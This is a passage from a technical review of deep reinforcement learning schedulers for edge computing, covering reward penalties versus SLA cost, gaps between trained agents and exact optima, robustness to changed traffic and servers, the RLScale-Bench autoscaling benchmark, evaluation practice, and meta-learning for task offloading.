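Suppose only one more task is to come, and it is critical with probability 0.5. If the scheduler serves the analytics task, the queues become three and two. A critical task needs a queue of at most one, so it will miss unless the second server finishes a task. The second server fails to finish one with probability 0.4, so the expected cost is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 2.0. If the scheduler gives up the analytics task, a critical task misses only when neither server finishes a task, which has probability 0.16. The expected cost is then 2 + 0.5 × 0.16 × 10 = 2.8, so serving is better.

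With two tasks to come, the same calculation gives 3.04 for serving and 3.22 for giving up, and with three it gives 3.70 and 3.52. The better choice changes from serving to giving up because the extra task in the queue has had time to interfere with more than one critical task. A scheduler that looks only one or two tasks ahead would therefore choose wrongly.

The smallest system has 81 combinations of queue lengths, two classes and 200 steps, which makes 32,400 states. The largest has about 3.9 million. The same model also gives the exact score of any policy that depends only on the state. Golla and colleagues tabulate the action a trained network selects in every state and compute the table's score, so luck in a test run doesn't affect the result.

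### A bonus changes the price of a miss

The agents learn from a reward that adds 1 for each task finished on time and subtracts a penalty for each miss and 0.1 for each use of the cloud. If the penalties are set to the operator's own weights, 10 for a critical miss and 2 for an analytics miss, each miss also forfeits the bonus of 1. Compared with finishing on time, a critical miss then lowers the reward by 11 and an analytics miss by 3, a ratio of 3.7 to 1 instead of the 5 to 1 the operator wanted.

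The general result takes a few lines. Let β be the bonus, *w* the penalty of a class and κ the charge for the cloud. The reward for one task is β, minus (*w* + β) if the task misses, minus κ if it goes to the cloud. The class of a task does not depend on what the scheduler does, so over T steps every policy faces the same expected number of tasks of each class, T × *p*. Adding up gives

expected total reward = T × β − T × sum of p × (w + β) × v − κ × (expected number of cloud placements)

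The first term is the same for every policy, so the policy with the highest reward minimises the other two terms, where each class is weighted by its penalty plus the bonus.

The shift matters in close decisions. Suppose serving an analytics task raises the chance of a critical miss by *x*. Under the operator's weights, the scheduler should serve the task if 10*x* < 2, so if *x* is below 0.2. Under the reward, ignoring the small charge for the cloud, it should serve the task if 11*x* < 3, so if *x* is below about 0.27. When *x* is between these values, a perfect learner will serve the task and put critical tasks at more risk than the operator wants. If both classes carry the same penalty of 6, the condition becomes 7*x* < 7, and the scheduler serves the analytics task unless doing so is certain to cause a critical miss.

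To correct the shift, the designer scales up the weights *e* and subtracts the bonus β, giving *w* = α × *e* − β. The factor α keeps the average penalty at its old value, which is 6 in the smallest system, so α = (6 + 1) / 6 = 1.167. The penalties become 11.67 − 1 = 10.67 for critical tasks and 2.33 − 1 = 1.33 for analytics tasks, and adding the bonus back restores the 5 to 1 ratio. Dropping the bonus and using the operator's weights would correct the shift more simply. The correction can also make a penalty negative. At a weight ratio of 50 to 1, the penalty for an analytics miss is about −0.73, which still works because only the sum of penalty and bonus matters.

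### How much the wrong reward costs a perfect learner

Dynamic programming can also maximise the reward instead of minimising the SLA cost, which gives the policy that a perfect learner of that reward would reach. The table shows how far the SLA cost of each of these policies is above the optimum.

| System | Optimum (SLA cost) | Operator's weights as penalties | Corrected penalties | Same penalty for all classes |
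|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers, 2 classes | 0.261 | 1.0% | 0.0% | 95% |
| 3 servers, 2 classes | 0.090 | 1.1% | 0.1% | 65% |
| 3 servers, 3 classes | 0.084 | 10.4% | 0.0% | 116% |
| 4 servers, 3 classes | 0.078 | 4.9% | 0.1% | 118% |

The class-blind penalty is by far the worse mistake. An agent that learns it perfectly minimises the overall miss rate, but in the smallest system it misses 10.2% of the critical tasks, nearly five times as many as the optimum. Reporting only the overall miss rate would hide this, because the agent misses 5.1% of all tasks, against 8.9% for the optimum.

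These figures depend on the weights. If the operator values both classes equally, the class-blind penalty is exactly right, but its results are 17% worse than the optimum at a ratio of 2 to 1 and 589% worse at 50 to 1. The uncorrected weights stay within 1.5% of the optimum up to a ratio of 10 to 1 but are 27% worse at 50 to 1, where the bonus is much larger than the analytics penalty. Discounting adds a separate error. With γ = 0.99, which the PPO and DQN agents use, the corrected reward gives results 4.1% worse than the optimum in the largest system.

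Some published designs penalise all failed tasks equally, whatever their class. Nieto, de la Iglesia and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning techniques for dynamic task offloading*, sort tasks into delay-sensitive, energy-sensitive and insensitive ones, but give every failed task the same reward of −0.1. They reason that a late result is useless but not catastrophic. That is defensible if the operator does not care which class fails, but otherwise the operator would get the wrong policy, however well the agent learned.

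Adaptive penalties can go wrong when their targets are unreachable. In *SLA aware deep reinforcement learning for adaptive EdgeCloud task scheduling* (2026), Yamsani and Chenna Reddy give Gold, Silver and Bronze tasks separate penalties that grow when a tier misses its target. Golla and colleagues rebuilt this design in the smallest system with a target of at most 5% misses per class, and it ended 38% to 58% above the optimum, depending on the version. No policy can meet both targets there. The exact solution shows that 0.62 times the critical miss rate plus 0.38 times the analytics miss rate is at least 0.059 for any scheduler, and two rates of 5% would give 0.05. Both penalties therefore kept rising, the analytics penalty faster in relative terms, until the effective ratio of critical to analytics penalty fell to between 1.5 and 2 to 1. The reconstruction required some guesses, including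 the starting penalties and how fast they change, so the percentages apply only to it. The problem with unreachable targets does not depend on those guesses.

### How close trained agents come

Once the reward is right, the remaining gap to the optimum comes from learning. Golla and colleagues trained PPO, DQN and A2C (an older relative of PPO that doesn't limit the size of updates). They tried only six settings for each algorithm and picked the one with the highest reward, without considering the SLA cost. They then trained each agent with ten different random seeds, for 100,000 steps in the smallest system.

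Golla and colleagues also wrote simple rules to compare with the agents. The SLA rule sends a task to the server with the lowest predicted latency if the task would meet its limit there, and otherwise to the cloud. The reservation rule adds a threshold to keep room for critical tasks, admitting a less urgent task to the edge only if its predicted latency is low enough. In the smallest system, the tuned threshold admits analytics tasks only when some queue is empty. The node-set rule further restricts task classes to certain edge servers, for example analytics tasks to the slow ones. These rules had an advantage over the agents because they were tuned on the exact model, which the agents had no access to. An operator without such a model would have to find the thresholds by experiment.

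In the smallest system, PPO ended 11% above the optimum on average with the operator's weights and 9% above with corrected penalties, a difference too small to distinguish from variation between runs. The tuned reservation rule was 16% above the optimum, and PPO with corrected penalties beat it in nine of ten runs. DQN ended 26% above the optimum. A2C was worse on average than the untuned SLA rule, which was 123% above the optimum.

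The larger systems changed the order. The table gives the distance above the optimum, averaged over ten runs for PPO.

| System | Best tuned rule | PPO, operator's weights | PPO, corrected penalties | PPO, same penalty for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 servers, 2 classes | 16% | 11% | 9% | 117% |
| 3 servers, 2 classes | 31% | 45% | 41% | 137% |
| 3 servers, 3 classes | 31% | 68% | 55% | 243% |
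| 4 servers, 3 classes | 21% | 76% | 68% | 286% |

The percentage gaps grow partly because the optimal cost is smaller in the larger systems, but the absolute gap of corrected PPO also more than doubles, from 0.02 in the smallest system to 0.05 in the largest. In both three-class systems, the node-set rule beat every PPO agent.

### Critical tasks account for most of the gap

The SLA cost is a sum over classes, so the gap to the optimum can be split by class. In the largest system, PPO with the operator's weights had miss rates of 2.6%, 1.7% and 9.9% for the three classes, from most to least urgent, compared with 1.0%, 0.2% and 11.5% for the optimum.

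- Critical tasks add 0.3 × 10 × 0.016 = 0.048 to the cost.
- The middle class adds 0.3 × 4 × 0.015 = 0.018.
- The least urgent class subtracts 0.4 × 1 × 0.016 = 0.006, because the agent serves it better than the optimum does.

Critical tasks account for 81% of the total gap of about 0.06. The agents have learned which class matters most but still let too many analytics tasks onto the edge. Critical misses may be hard to learn from because they are rare and because the decision that caused a miss may have come several steps earlier. At a miss rate of 1% to 3%, a batch of 1,024 steps with about 300 critical tasks contains only three to nine critical misses. Golla and colleagues did not test this explanation.

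More training did not help. PPO trained in the largest system for two million steps, ten times the normal budget, ended 102% above the optimum with the operator's weights and 75% above it with corrected penalties. Neither figure differs significantly from the shorter runs, and the learning curves rose and fell without a trend. The longer runs kept the settings chosen for the shorter ones, including a rather high learning rate of 0.001. A rate that shrinks during training might have settled closer to the optimum, so the result rules out longer training alone as a remedy, but not better tuning.

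Another agent, a constrained PPO, treats the miss rates as limits, using a Lagrangian method that raises the penalty for a class while its miss rate exceeds a target. This time the targets were reachable, because they were the optimum's own miss rates. In the smallest system, the constrained PPO ended 10% above the optimum and beat the reservation rule in all ten runs, but only one run met the critical target of 2.1%. In the largest system, it ended 68% above the optimum and no run met both targets. Neither result differs significantly from plain PPO with the operator's weights. The penalty rose only slightly after each batch, from 10 to 13.7 in the smallest system, which was too slow to stop the violations.

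### Is the gap a fault of reinforcement learning?

Agents came closer to known optima in other work, at least on small systems. *Empirical Evaluation of Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Service Control* (Walton and Nicolosi, 2026) has an agent choose among five speeds for a single server with one queue. PPO, A2C and REINFORCE (the simplest policy-based method) all ended close to the optimum, which is a set of thresholds on the queue length. A2C needed 2.3 million decisions to reach the target level, over twenty times as many as Golla and colleagues gave it, so their poor result for A2C may reflect a short run.

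Dai and Gluzman (2020), in *Queueing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO on networks of servers and found its policies near-optimal wherever they could compute the optimum. *Processing Network Controls via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports policies within 1% of the optimum on a network of two servers and three job classes. Dai and Gluzman added three techniques to standard PPO to reduce noise in the estimates of how good a state is. One of these techniques needs the transition probabilities, which operators rarely know.

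Without such help, a learner can fail even on textbook problems. When one server handles several classes of job, the best policy is the cμ-rule, which serves classes in descending order of waiting cost multiplied by service speed. In *Differentiable Discrete Event Simulation for Queuing Network Control* (2024), REINFORCE failed to learn that order, even with 100 simulated runs per update.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *QGym*, tested standard PPO on 20 queueing problems, and the queues grew out of control in all of them. When they barred PPO from assigning servers to empty queues, it did better than the classical rules in 77% of comparisons. It still did much worse in the largest case, a hospital with 497 beds, where its average queue was about 23,000 patients, compared with 440 for the cμ-rule. By November 2026, the basic instability no longer looks like the main problem. *Zeroth-Order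 Policy Optimization for Scheduling in Queueing Networks* (2026) finds PPO 7% better than the best simple rule in one of four networks and within 1% of it in the other three.

So the gap of 41% to 76% probably reflects the use of standard library agents with modest tuning more than reinforcement learning in general. Many edge schedulers are built with such agents, however.

### Five changes to the smallest system

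An exact optimum also gives a proper yardstick when conditions change, since one can solve the changed system again. Golla and colleagues changed the smallest system in five ways, one at a time:

- Each waiting task adds 20 ms instead of 15 ms.
- Servers finish a task with probability 0.55 instead of 0.6.
- Background traffic rises from 0.2 to 0.3 tasks per step.
- Background tasks arrive at random with the same average.
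- The cloud meets the analytics limit half the time.

Every policy was first applied to the changed systems without retraining or retuning. PPO with the operator's weights ended 6% to 27% above the new optimum, and the reservation rule 6% to 16% above. PPO beat the rule in eight of ten runs when waiting times rose and when background traffic became random, and in no run under the other three changes. Another 25,600 steps of training in the changed system moved the PPO average by at most 7 percentage points. Retuning the reservation rule gave the same threshold every time.

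The old exact policy, which was optimal for the original system, ended 0.2% to 23% above the new optimum. It stayed within 3.4% when servers were slower or waits were longer, but was 11% above when background traffic became random and 23% above when background traffic increased. In that last case, the unchanged reservation rule, which lets analytics in when a queue is empty, was only 6% above. The exact policy relied on a fixed timetable of background tasks that no longer held, whereas the reservation rule doesn't use a timetable. These are mild changes to a small system, and the agents had a class-aware reward. Class-blind PPO was 99% to 229% above the optimum throughout.

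### What a weak baseline hides

In the largest system, corrected PPO has an SLA cost of 0.131, compared with 0.511 for the SLA rule and 0.300 for class-blind PPO. A paper could truthfully report a 74% reduction against a sensible rule and a 56% reduction against an earlier style of agent. Those comparisons would not reveal that the same agent's SLA cost is 39% higher than the node-set rule's and 68% higher than the optimum.

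The usual baselines in this field resemble the SLA rule or are weaker. Nieto and colleagues compare their agent with running everything on the device, at the edge or in the cloud, with random choice, and with other learned agents. Yamsani and Chenna Reddy report 41.6% fewer SLA violations than the best of three standard queueing orders and an agent without SLA information. None of the three queueing orders reserves capacity for important tasks ahead of time, as a good policy must here. The rebuilt version of their design performed worse than the tuned reservation rule in all ten runs.

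*ARGOS* (Mateos-Bravo, Laso and colleagues, 2026) trains DQN and PPO agents to adjust how much data a city's traffic heatmap uses and how often it refreshes, on a cluster of three unequal machines. The agents beat a fixed setting in the middle of the allowed range in every test run, but they reached only 67% to 72% of the reward of a fixed setting carefully chosen from nine candidates for each workload. Each agent had trained for only 2,048 decisions, however.

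Which scheduler performs better also depends on the load. Wang, Sedlak and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Comparison of Scheduling Algorithms on Heterogeneous Edge Clusters*, found that DQN, trained for only ten episodes, beat a threshold rule under light load but trailed it by nearly 29 percentage points under heavy load. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) takes up the same comparison for adaptive resource control.

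A tuned rule is an easier baseline to obtain than the optimum, but it can also mislead. The reservation rule was 16% above the optimum in the smallest system and 89% above it in the system with three servers and three classes. In that larger system, PPO beat the rule in nearly every run but was still 55% to 68% above the optimum.

### Limits of the benchmark

The systems are synthetic. Waiting time grows linearly with queue length, the cloud is modelled only as a probability of finishing on time, and radio links and energy use are left out, so the percentages may not carry over to a real network. The reward result does carry over, because its proof assumes only that a task's class does not depend on the scheduler's actions. The agents all come from one software library and were tuned on a small budget. Only PPO was run in the larger systems, and the longer training run covered only one of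 those systems.

The agents probably perform better than they would in a real network, because they see the exact queue lengths at every step. Golla and colleagues expect that a real network's delayed or noisy measurements would widen the gap.

The method is also practical only up to four or five edge servers, since a sixth would bring the number of states to about 213 million. For larger systems, Golla and colleagues suggest using approximate dynamic programming as a reference, or testing the reward and the agent on a reduced model with fewer servers, where a mistake in the penalties shows up in under a second of computing.

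## Performance when workloads, channels or servers change

Golla and colleagues altered their smallest system in five mild ways, and even the policy that had been exactly optimal before the changes was up to 23% above the new optimum. Real edge networks change more than that. Traffic and radio channels can differ from the training data, servers and users can come and go, the operator can change how it weighs delay against energy, and other learning agents can change their behaviour. A trained policy fails for a different reason in each case.

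### Traffic and channels

Suppose the phone from the worked example learns at a quiet site, where the edge server never has more than six tasks waiting. Offloading there takes at most 0.75 s, compared with 1 s on the phone. Each PPO update therefore makes offloading more likely, and none trains the network to offload less as the queue grows. At a busy site with twelve tasks waiting, the policy will probably still offload, and the task will then take 1.35 s. The policy was right for the quiet site, but its training data included no queues of nine or more tasks, where the phone is faster.

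DQN predicts delays, so it could in principle extend a trend. Most of these networks consist of units that output either zero or a straight-line function of their inputs, so far enough outside the training data their predictions continue in straight lines. That may do for queue length, because delay in the worked example grows in a straight line with the queue. It does not do for arrival rate. If a server finishes ten tasks a second on average, and arrivals and task lengths are random in the standard textbook way, a task spends on average

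1 / (10 − λ) seconds

there, where λ is the number of tasks arriving per second. That is 0.17 s at four tasks a second and 0.25 s at six. A network that has met only rates up to six and continues in a straight line predicts about 0.40 s at a rate of 9.5, where the true figure is 2 s. It would offload a task that the phone could finish in 1 s.

In *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Radio Access Networks* (2025), Demirel, Wang and colleagues at the equipment maker Ericsson measured a failure of this kind on simulated 5G channels. They trained DQN agents for link adaptation, in which the base station chooses how many bits to pack into each transmission. Packing in too many means the phone cannot decode the packet and the station has to resend it, while packing in too few wastes capacity. The usual rule adjusts the choice so that about 10% of packets fail.

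Demirel and colleagues compared two agents that had the same network and the same amount of training data. One trained only on full-buffer traffic, in which every user always has data waiting, and the other on randomly varied cells, loads and traffic types. They performed equally well on full-buffer traffic, but the broadly trained agent was ahead by a factor of about four on bursty mobile-broadband traffic and about two on mixed traffic. It is unclear from the paper whether these factors refer to throughput itself or to the improvement over the rule, but the ranking is the same either way.

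Interference probably explains much of the gap. With full buffers, every frequency is busy in every time slot, so interference from neighbouring cells stays steady and the latest channel report reliably indicates conditions for the next transmission. Bursty users switch the interference on and off, which makes the report less reliable. The narrowly trained agent also lost throughput with a single user close to the base station, where it failed to detect that the channel was nearly perfect and sent too few bits.

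### The number of servers and users

A change in the number of servers can make a neural network unusable. Tang and Wong's network has inputs and outputs for exactly five servers, so the devices could not use a sixth. *Generalizable Pareto-Optimal Offloading with Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Edge Computing* (2025) describes an earlier offloading method whose network had to be redesigned and retrained whenever the number of servers changed.

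Some newer schedulers use attention so that they can handle any number of servers. The network scores every server with the same function, converts the scores into weights that add up to 1, and summarises the cluster as the weighted average of the servers' features. This summary changes as servers are added. Suppose one idle server has a score of 2 and all the others have 0. The weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, so the idle server gets 7.4 / (7.4 + 15), or 33% of the weight, among 16 servers and 7.4 / (7.4 + 47), or 14%, among 48. If the scheduler was trained on 16 servers and then runs on 48, its later layers receive a summary in which the idle server has less than half the weight it had in training.

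In *SCALE*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of drift in a scheduler for AI-agent jobs made of many dependent steps. They trained it on a simulated cluster of 16 servers and ran it on 32 and 48 without further training. The plain attention network ran on 48 servers without any error, but adding a training penalty that keeps the summary's statistics stable cut the average response time there by 8.9%.

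When each device runs its own agent, adding users does not change the size of each agent's neural network, but it can change which policy is right. In Tang and Wong's simulation, the servers can handle all the work from the 50 devices but would reach capacity at 67. Beyond that, some work has to stay on the devices, and agents that had learned to offload nearly everything would overload the servers.

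### The balance between delay and energy

When the operator changes the weights on delay and energy, the definition of a good decision changes, but the system responds exactly as before and the neural network receives familiar inputs. Suppose the phone in the worked example trained with equal weights and is now plugged into a charger, so only delay matters. It should stop offloading when eight tasks are waiting, but it will still join a queue of 17 because the neural network has no input for the weights.

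Demirel and colleagues trained three separate policies whose rewards penalised failed transmissions with weights of 0, 0.5 and 2. For fast-moving users, raising the weight from 0 to 2 cut the gain over the rule in bits sent per unit of radio spectrum from about 40% to about 15%, and cut the share of failed packets from double digits to a few per cent. An operator can change the rule's 10% target by editing a setting, but the learned policies had no such setting, so each new balance between bits sent and failed packets required retraining.

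*Generalizable Pareto-Optimal Offloading with Reinforcement Learning in Mobile Edge Computing* points out that an operator may also not know its preferences when the designer trains the agent, and that covering many possible preferences can require a lot of computing and storage.

### Other learning agents

Agents that learn at the same time disrupt one another's training, but a change in one agent's policy can also cause problems after training has ended. Suppose the two phones that choose between edge servers A and B have been trained, and phone 1 has learned to use A because phone 2 always used B. If phone 2's owner then buys a new phone whose policy prefers A, the two phones slow each other down. Phone 1 will keep choosing A if its network no longer trains. A test that varied only the servers, links and tasks would not reveal this weakness, because those have stayed the same.

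The risk is greatest when each device decides for itself. Hortelano and colleagues warn that such agents may congest the radio channels as well as the servers. *Intelligent Offloading in Vehicular Edge Computing* (2025), a survey of learned offloading for vehicles, mentions a system whose agents converged at different speeds. If training stops for all of them at once, the slower agents may still be adjusting, so the faster ones may have adapted to behaviour that was still changing.

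### RLScale-Bench: one training workload and five others

*When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* introduced RLScale-Bench, the most systematic test of changed traffic, in June 2026. The benchmark simulates a container autoscaler, a program that adds or removes copies (replicas) of a service as demand changes. Every 15 s, the autoscaler observes six numbers: processor use, memory use, request rate, latency, error rate and the current number of replicas. It can then add or remove up to two replicas, keeping the total between one and ten. A violation is a step in which the slowest 5% of requests take longer than 500 ms or more than 5% of requests fail. The reward falls by 0.01 for each replica in each step and by 1 for each violation.

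The comparison tests six learning algorithms against the rule used by Kubernetes, a widely used container platform. The rule multiplies the current number of replicas by the processor use in per cent, divides by 70 and rounds up, which aims at 70% use. PPO, DQN and A2C choose directly among the five possible changes. SAC, TD3 and DDPG are designed for continuous actions, so a wrapper converts their output into one of the five.

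All six algorithms used the same size of network and trained for 50,000 steps, with five random seeds each, on one workload, called "variable", in which the request rate wanders at random between 30 and 250 a minute. The trained agents then ran for a simulated hour on that workload and, without further training, on five others: a constant rate of about 100, a wave between 50 and 200, a ramp from 50 to 250, a bursty pattern with random spikes between 50 and 300, and a flash crowd that triples the rate from 80 to 240 before it falls back. Including the rule and a scheduler that acts at random, there were 240 runs.

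The table gives the average number of violations per run, and the cost on bursty traffic compared with the rule's.

| Scheduler | Constant | Wave | Ramp | Variable (training) | Bursty | Flash | Cost on bursty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.8 | 30.0 | 15.0 | – |
| PPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 12.6 | 13.7 | 19.1 | +24% |
| SAC | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 8.1 | 18.9 | +48% |
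| A2C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 12.9 | 12.4 | 23.3 | +52% |
| DQN | 0.1 | 5.3 | 6.1 | 31.2 | 17.4 | 32.5 | +16% |
| Random | 0.1 | 152.3 | 216.2 | 115.7 | 33.4 | 68.8 | +136% |

PPO and the rule both handled the constant, wave and ramp workloads without a violation. On all six workloads, the rule had a lower cost than PPO and every other scheduler that worked at all. DDPG's cost was lower still because it settled on a single replica with every seed, and it had up to 989 violations in a run. TD3 averaged 60% of DDPG's violations on every workload with changing traffic, and its cost was the same on all six workloads. This fits three seeds stuck at one replica and two stuck near the maximum of ten, in which case TD3's average describes none of the five policies.

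In the table, the rule trails the best agents on bursty traffic but not on flash traffic, although the abstract reports that it trails on both. On flash traffic the rule had 15.0 violations, compared with 18.9 for SAC, the best agent. The agents' results varied widely between seeds, with a standard deviation of 17.8 for PPO and 24.6 for SAC, so the rule's lead could be due to chance.

RLScale-Bench is also weaker evidence of damage from distribution shift than it looks. RLScale-Bench concludes from the 13.7 and 19.1 violations that PPO failed to extrapolate, but PPO already had 12.6 on the workload it was trained on. SAC's violations rose more, from 1.9 to 8.1 on bursty traffic, but those of the rule, which is not trained, also rose, from 10.8 to 30.0, so bursty traffic is harder even without a distribution shift. Comparing SAC with an agent trained on bursty traffic would show how much of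 its rise is due to the shift, but the benchmark does not include such an agent. The shifts are also moderate, because four of the five new workloads stay within the range of request rates seen in training and differ only in how the rate changes over time.

The absolute numbers may also be unreliable. The benchmark counts the steps with a violation in each 240-step run, yet some averages far exceed 240. The dollar costs are much lower than the stated price per replica implies, but they rise roughly in proportion to the number of replicas, so comparisons between schedulers are more trustworthy than the absolute figures.

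The autoscaling simulator's results on changing traffic apply fairly directly to edge servers, where operators also run services in containers and have to decide how many replicas to keep. The results do not cover offloading, because the simulator has no radio link, no choice between servers and no battery. Its designers calibrated it on a small test cluster running a demonstration web shop. It also lets a service grow to ten replicas without taking capacity from anything else, whereas on a small edge server an extra replica for one service can make another service miss its deadlines.

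### The price of fewer violations on bursts

The case for learning rests on bursty traffic, where PPO had 54% fewer violations than the rule at a 24% higher cost, and SAC had 73% fewer at a 48% higher cost. The difference between PPO and the rule is several times the variation between seeds. Judging by the costs, PPO kept about half a replica more than the rule on average, or roughly 130 replica-steps over the hour, and avoided about 16 violations. Taken at face value, that is eight replica-steps for each violation avoided, while the reward treats a violation as equivalent to a hundred replica-steps. The extra replicas may therefore be worth running, and should be for an operator who loses customers over slow responses.

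But the agents also cost more than the rule in calm conditions. PPO cost 41% more on constant traffic and 36% more on the wave, although neither PPO nor the rule had any violations. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* calls this pattern a "transfer tax", meaning that the algorithms that hold up best on new traffic use more resources on all traffic. SAC averaged 3.2 to 3.8 replicas depending on the workload, and PPO averaged 2.7 to 3.2.

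Spare capacity is a more plausible explanation for the agents' advantage than proactive scaling, which the designers credit. The agents can hardly be predicting the spikes, since these arrive at random and the six numbers the agents observe contain no history. In the simulator, processor use in per cent is 5 plus 0.7 times the requests per minute per replica, so one replica handling 80 requests a minute runs at 61% and the rule does not add a second. If the rate jumps to 240, the service needs three replicas, and the rule starts adding them only after the jump. An agent that habitually keeps an extra replica already has some of that capacity.

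An operator could get the same protection by lowering the rule's target. At a target of 60% instead of 70%, each replica would handle about 79 requests a minute instead of 93, so the rule would keep about 18% more replicas. The benchmark includes only the 70% setting, a common production default, so PPO's advantage on bursts may come from what it learned or just from the amount of capacity it held. Testing the rule at several targets would show which.

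A deep reinforcement learning agent adapts only while it is learning. Once its weights stop changing, its past training determines how it responds to new traffic, so it is no more adaptive than a fixed rule. An agent that keeps learning in use can adapt, but it makes poor decisions until it converges again, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. They favour deep reinforcement learning partly for its adaptability, but list generalisation and robustness among the field's open problems.

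The strongest evidence that learned schedulers can generalise comes from Demirel and colleagues. They trained an agent on about three billion samples from varied conditions in a 5G simulator, and it beat the usual scheduling rule in all five test scenarios, none of them seen in training. Its throughput was about 10% higher with full buffers and about 20% higher for users moving at 100 to 200 km/h, although the fastest users in training moved at 108 km/h. So a learned policy can extrapolate, at least in simulation and after broad training.

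### How researchers test their schedulers

The most detailed count of evaluation practice covers offloading papers from 2020 and 2021. Hortelano and colleagues found 155 papers in one database, 81 from the first year and 74 from the second, and reviewed the 140 that were on topic. Their findings on testing were these:

- One paper used real hardware, a laptop and several Raspberry Pi computers. Almost all the others relied on simulation.
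- 79 papers, or 56%, did not say which software ran the simulation.
- Four papers released their code.
- Four papers simulated as many as 1,000 devices.
- None tested what happens when the agent, or part of the network, fails.

Most papers compared only one or two reinforcement learning methods with other algorithms and did not explain the choice. New tasks arrived over time in 89 of the 140 papers. The radio channel varied in 88 and stayed fixed in the other 52. These changes in tasks and channels were part of the training conditions, so they do not test how a policy performs in conditions it was not trained on.

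Later reviews suggest that practice improved slowly. Rasool, Kumar and Islam (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Optimization Techniques for Computation Offloading*, coded 30 papers in detail across five families of methods. They found real-world tests in 33% of the papers on heuristics, which are hand-designed search procedures, and in none of those on machine learning. Each family had about six papers, so 33% means two papers. The review also gives its total as 70, 71 and 74 studies in different places, so its percentages are only rough. Khushbokova and Sahni, in *Machine Learning for Edge Computing and Task Placement in 5G/6G Architectures*, also report a reliance on simulation, often with fewer than ten edge servers, and say that code is rarely published, but they give no counts.

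There is less evidence on seeds and baselines. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* attributes the conflicting claims about learned control to single-seed runs, untuned rules and too few workloads, but does not count how common each problem is. In its own experiments, a single TD3 run could have made the algorithm look either free of violations or useless, depending on the seed. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for 6G AI-RAN* recommends using several seeds, giving confidence intervals and clearly separating training results from evaluation results. For systems with many agents, it also recommends reporting what information the agents exchange and how training dealt with their changing behaviour. It does not consider a policy ready for deployment if the policy works only under normal traffic.

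Some work from 2026 meets part of this standard. *On-Device Deep Reinforcement Learning for Decentralized Task Offloading* (2026) runs its agent on real edge devices connected over 5G, and *Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Driven Resource Management in the IoT-Edge-Cloud Computing Continuum* (Wang, 2026) evaluates learned schedulers on a mix of commercial cloud machines and edge devices. *LLM-Enhanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Task Offloading in Collaborative Edge Computing* (2026) varies task size, computation per task and failure rate in a network of ten nodes. At a 25% failure rate, its method's task success rate was about 12% higher than that of a multi-agent version of PPO when tasks failed during execution, and about 17% higher when transmissions failed. Both schedulers are learned, so the comparison does not show whether a tuned rule would have done as well.

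## Methods that help a scheduler transfer to new conditions

Retraining a scheduler from scratch at every new site takes hundreds of thousands of decisions, many of them bad. Most methods that avoid this either prepare a policy so that a little further training is enough, or train it on so many different systems that it needs none. A scheduler can also keep learning for as long as it runs, but this takes processor time away from its users.

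### Meta-learning: a starting point that adapts quickly

Meta-learning produces good starting weights instead of a finished policy. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptive Task Offloading in Edge Computing based on Meta Reinforcement Learning*, applied it to apps made of dependent tasks, like those that Yan and colleagues scheduled. The dependencies form a directed acyclic graph (DAG), in which an arrow from one task to another means the second must wait for the first. The policy assigns each task to the phone or the edge server and tries to finish the last task as early as possible. As in the worked example, the phone runs at 1 GHz and its share of the server at 10 GHz.

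The network reads the graph as a list. Each task gets a rank, which is its offloading time (upload, computation and return) plus the highest rank among the tasks that wait for it. Sorting by descending rank puts every task ahead of those that depend on it. Each row contains the task's position, data size and processor cycles, along with the positions of up to 12 tasks it depends on and up to 12 that depend on it, with −1 in the empty places. One LSTM reads the rows in order, and a second outputs the decisions one by one, using attention to look back at the whole list. The same weights process every row, so the network can handle an app of 20 tasks or 50.

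Training alternates between two updates, and each kind of app or link speed counts as a separate environment *i*. In the inner update, a phone downloads the starting weights θ, tries 20 schedules per graph and takes *m* = 3 PPO steps with learning rate α, which gives it adapted weights θ′ᵢ. In the outer update, the edge server collects the adapted weights and moves the starting point towards them:

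θ ← θ + β × average over i of (θ′ᵢ − θ) / (α × m)

where β is the outer learning rate. In a new environment, the phone runs only the inner update.

The difference from ordinary pretraining can be seen in a policy with one weight, the queue length at which the phone stops offloading. At site A the best value is 4, and each gradient step closes 10% of the remaining distance to it. At site B the best value is 12, and each step closes 50%. Pretraining on both sites together settles at 10.7, where one step at site A moves the weight as far down as one step at site B moves it up. Three more steps at site A only lower it to 8.9. The outer update settles at 10.1, where the movements over three steps at each site cancel, and three steps at site A then lower the weight to 8.5.

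The original form of meta-learning minimises the error that remains after the three steps. It would start at 5.0 and reach 4.7 at site A and 11.1 at site B. That form needs gradients of gradients, which Wang, Hu and colleagues avoided because they required too much computation for their network. In this example, the update without them loses most of the benefit, although a network with many weights may behave differently.

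Wang, Hu and colleagues tested the method in simulation on new graph shapes, numbers of tasks and link speeds. For apps of 20 tasks, they found the optimum by trying all of the roughly one million possible plans. They compared the method with a network pretrained in the ordinary way and then fine-tuned, and with a rule called HEFT, which takes tasks in order of rank and puts each one where it would finish earliest. The table gives each method's latency above the optimum.

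| Test set | HEFT rule | Fine-tuning, 20 updates | Meta-learning, 20 updates | Fine-tuning, 100 updates | Meta-learning, 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph shape 1 | 18% | 20% | 16% | 16% | 6% |
| Graph shape 2 | 44% | 24% | 17% | 15% | 8% |
| Graph shape 3 | 35% | 29% | 21% | 18% | 6% |
| 20 tasks, mixed shapes | 22% | 19% | 16% | 16% | 8% |
| Link at 5.5 Mbit/s | 21% | 23% | 17% | 17% | 8% |
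| Link at 8.5 Mbit/s | 21% | 17% | 12% | 12% | 7% |
| Link at 11.5 Mbit/s | 24% | 12% | 8% | 9% | 5% |

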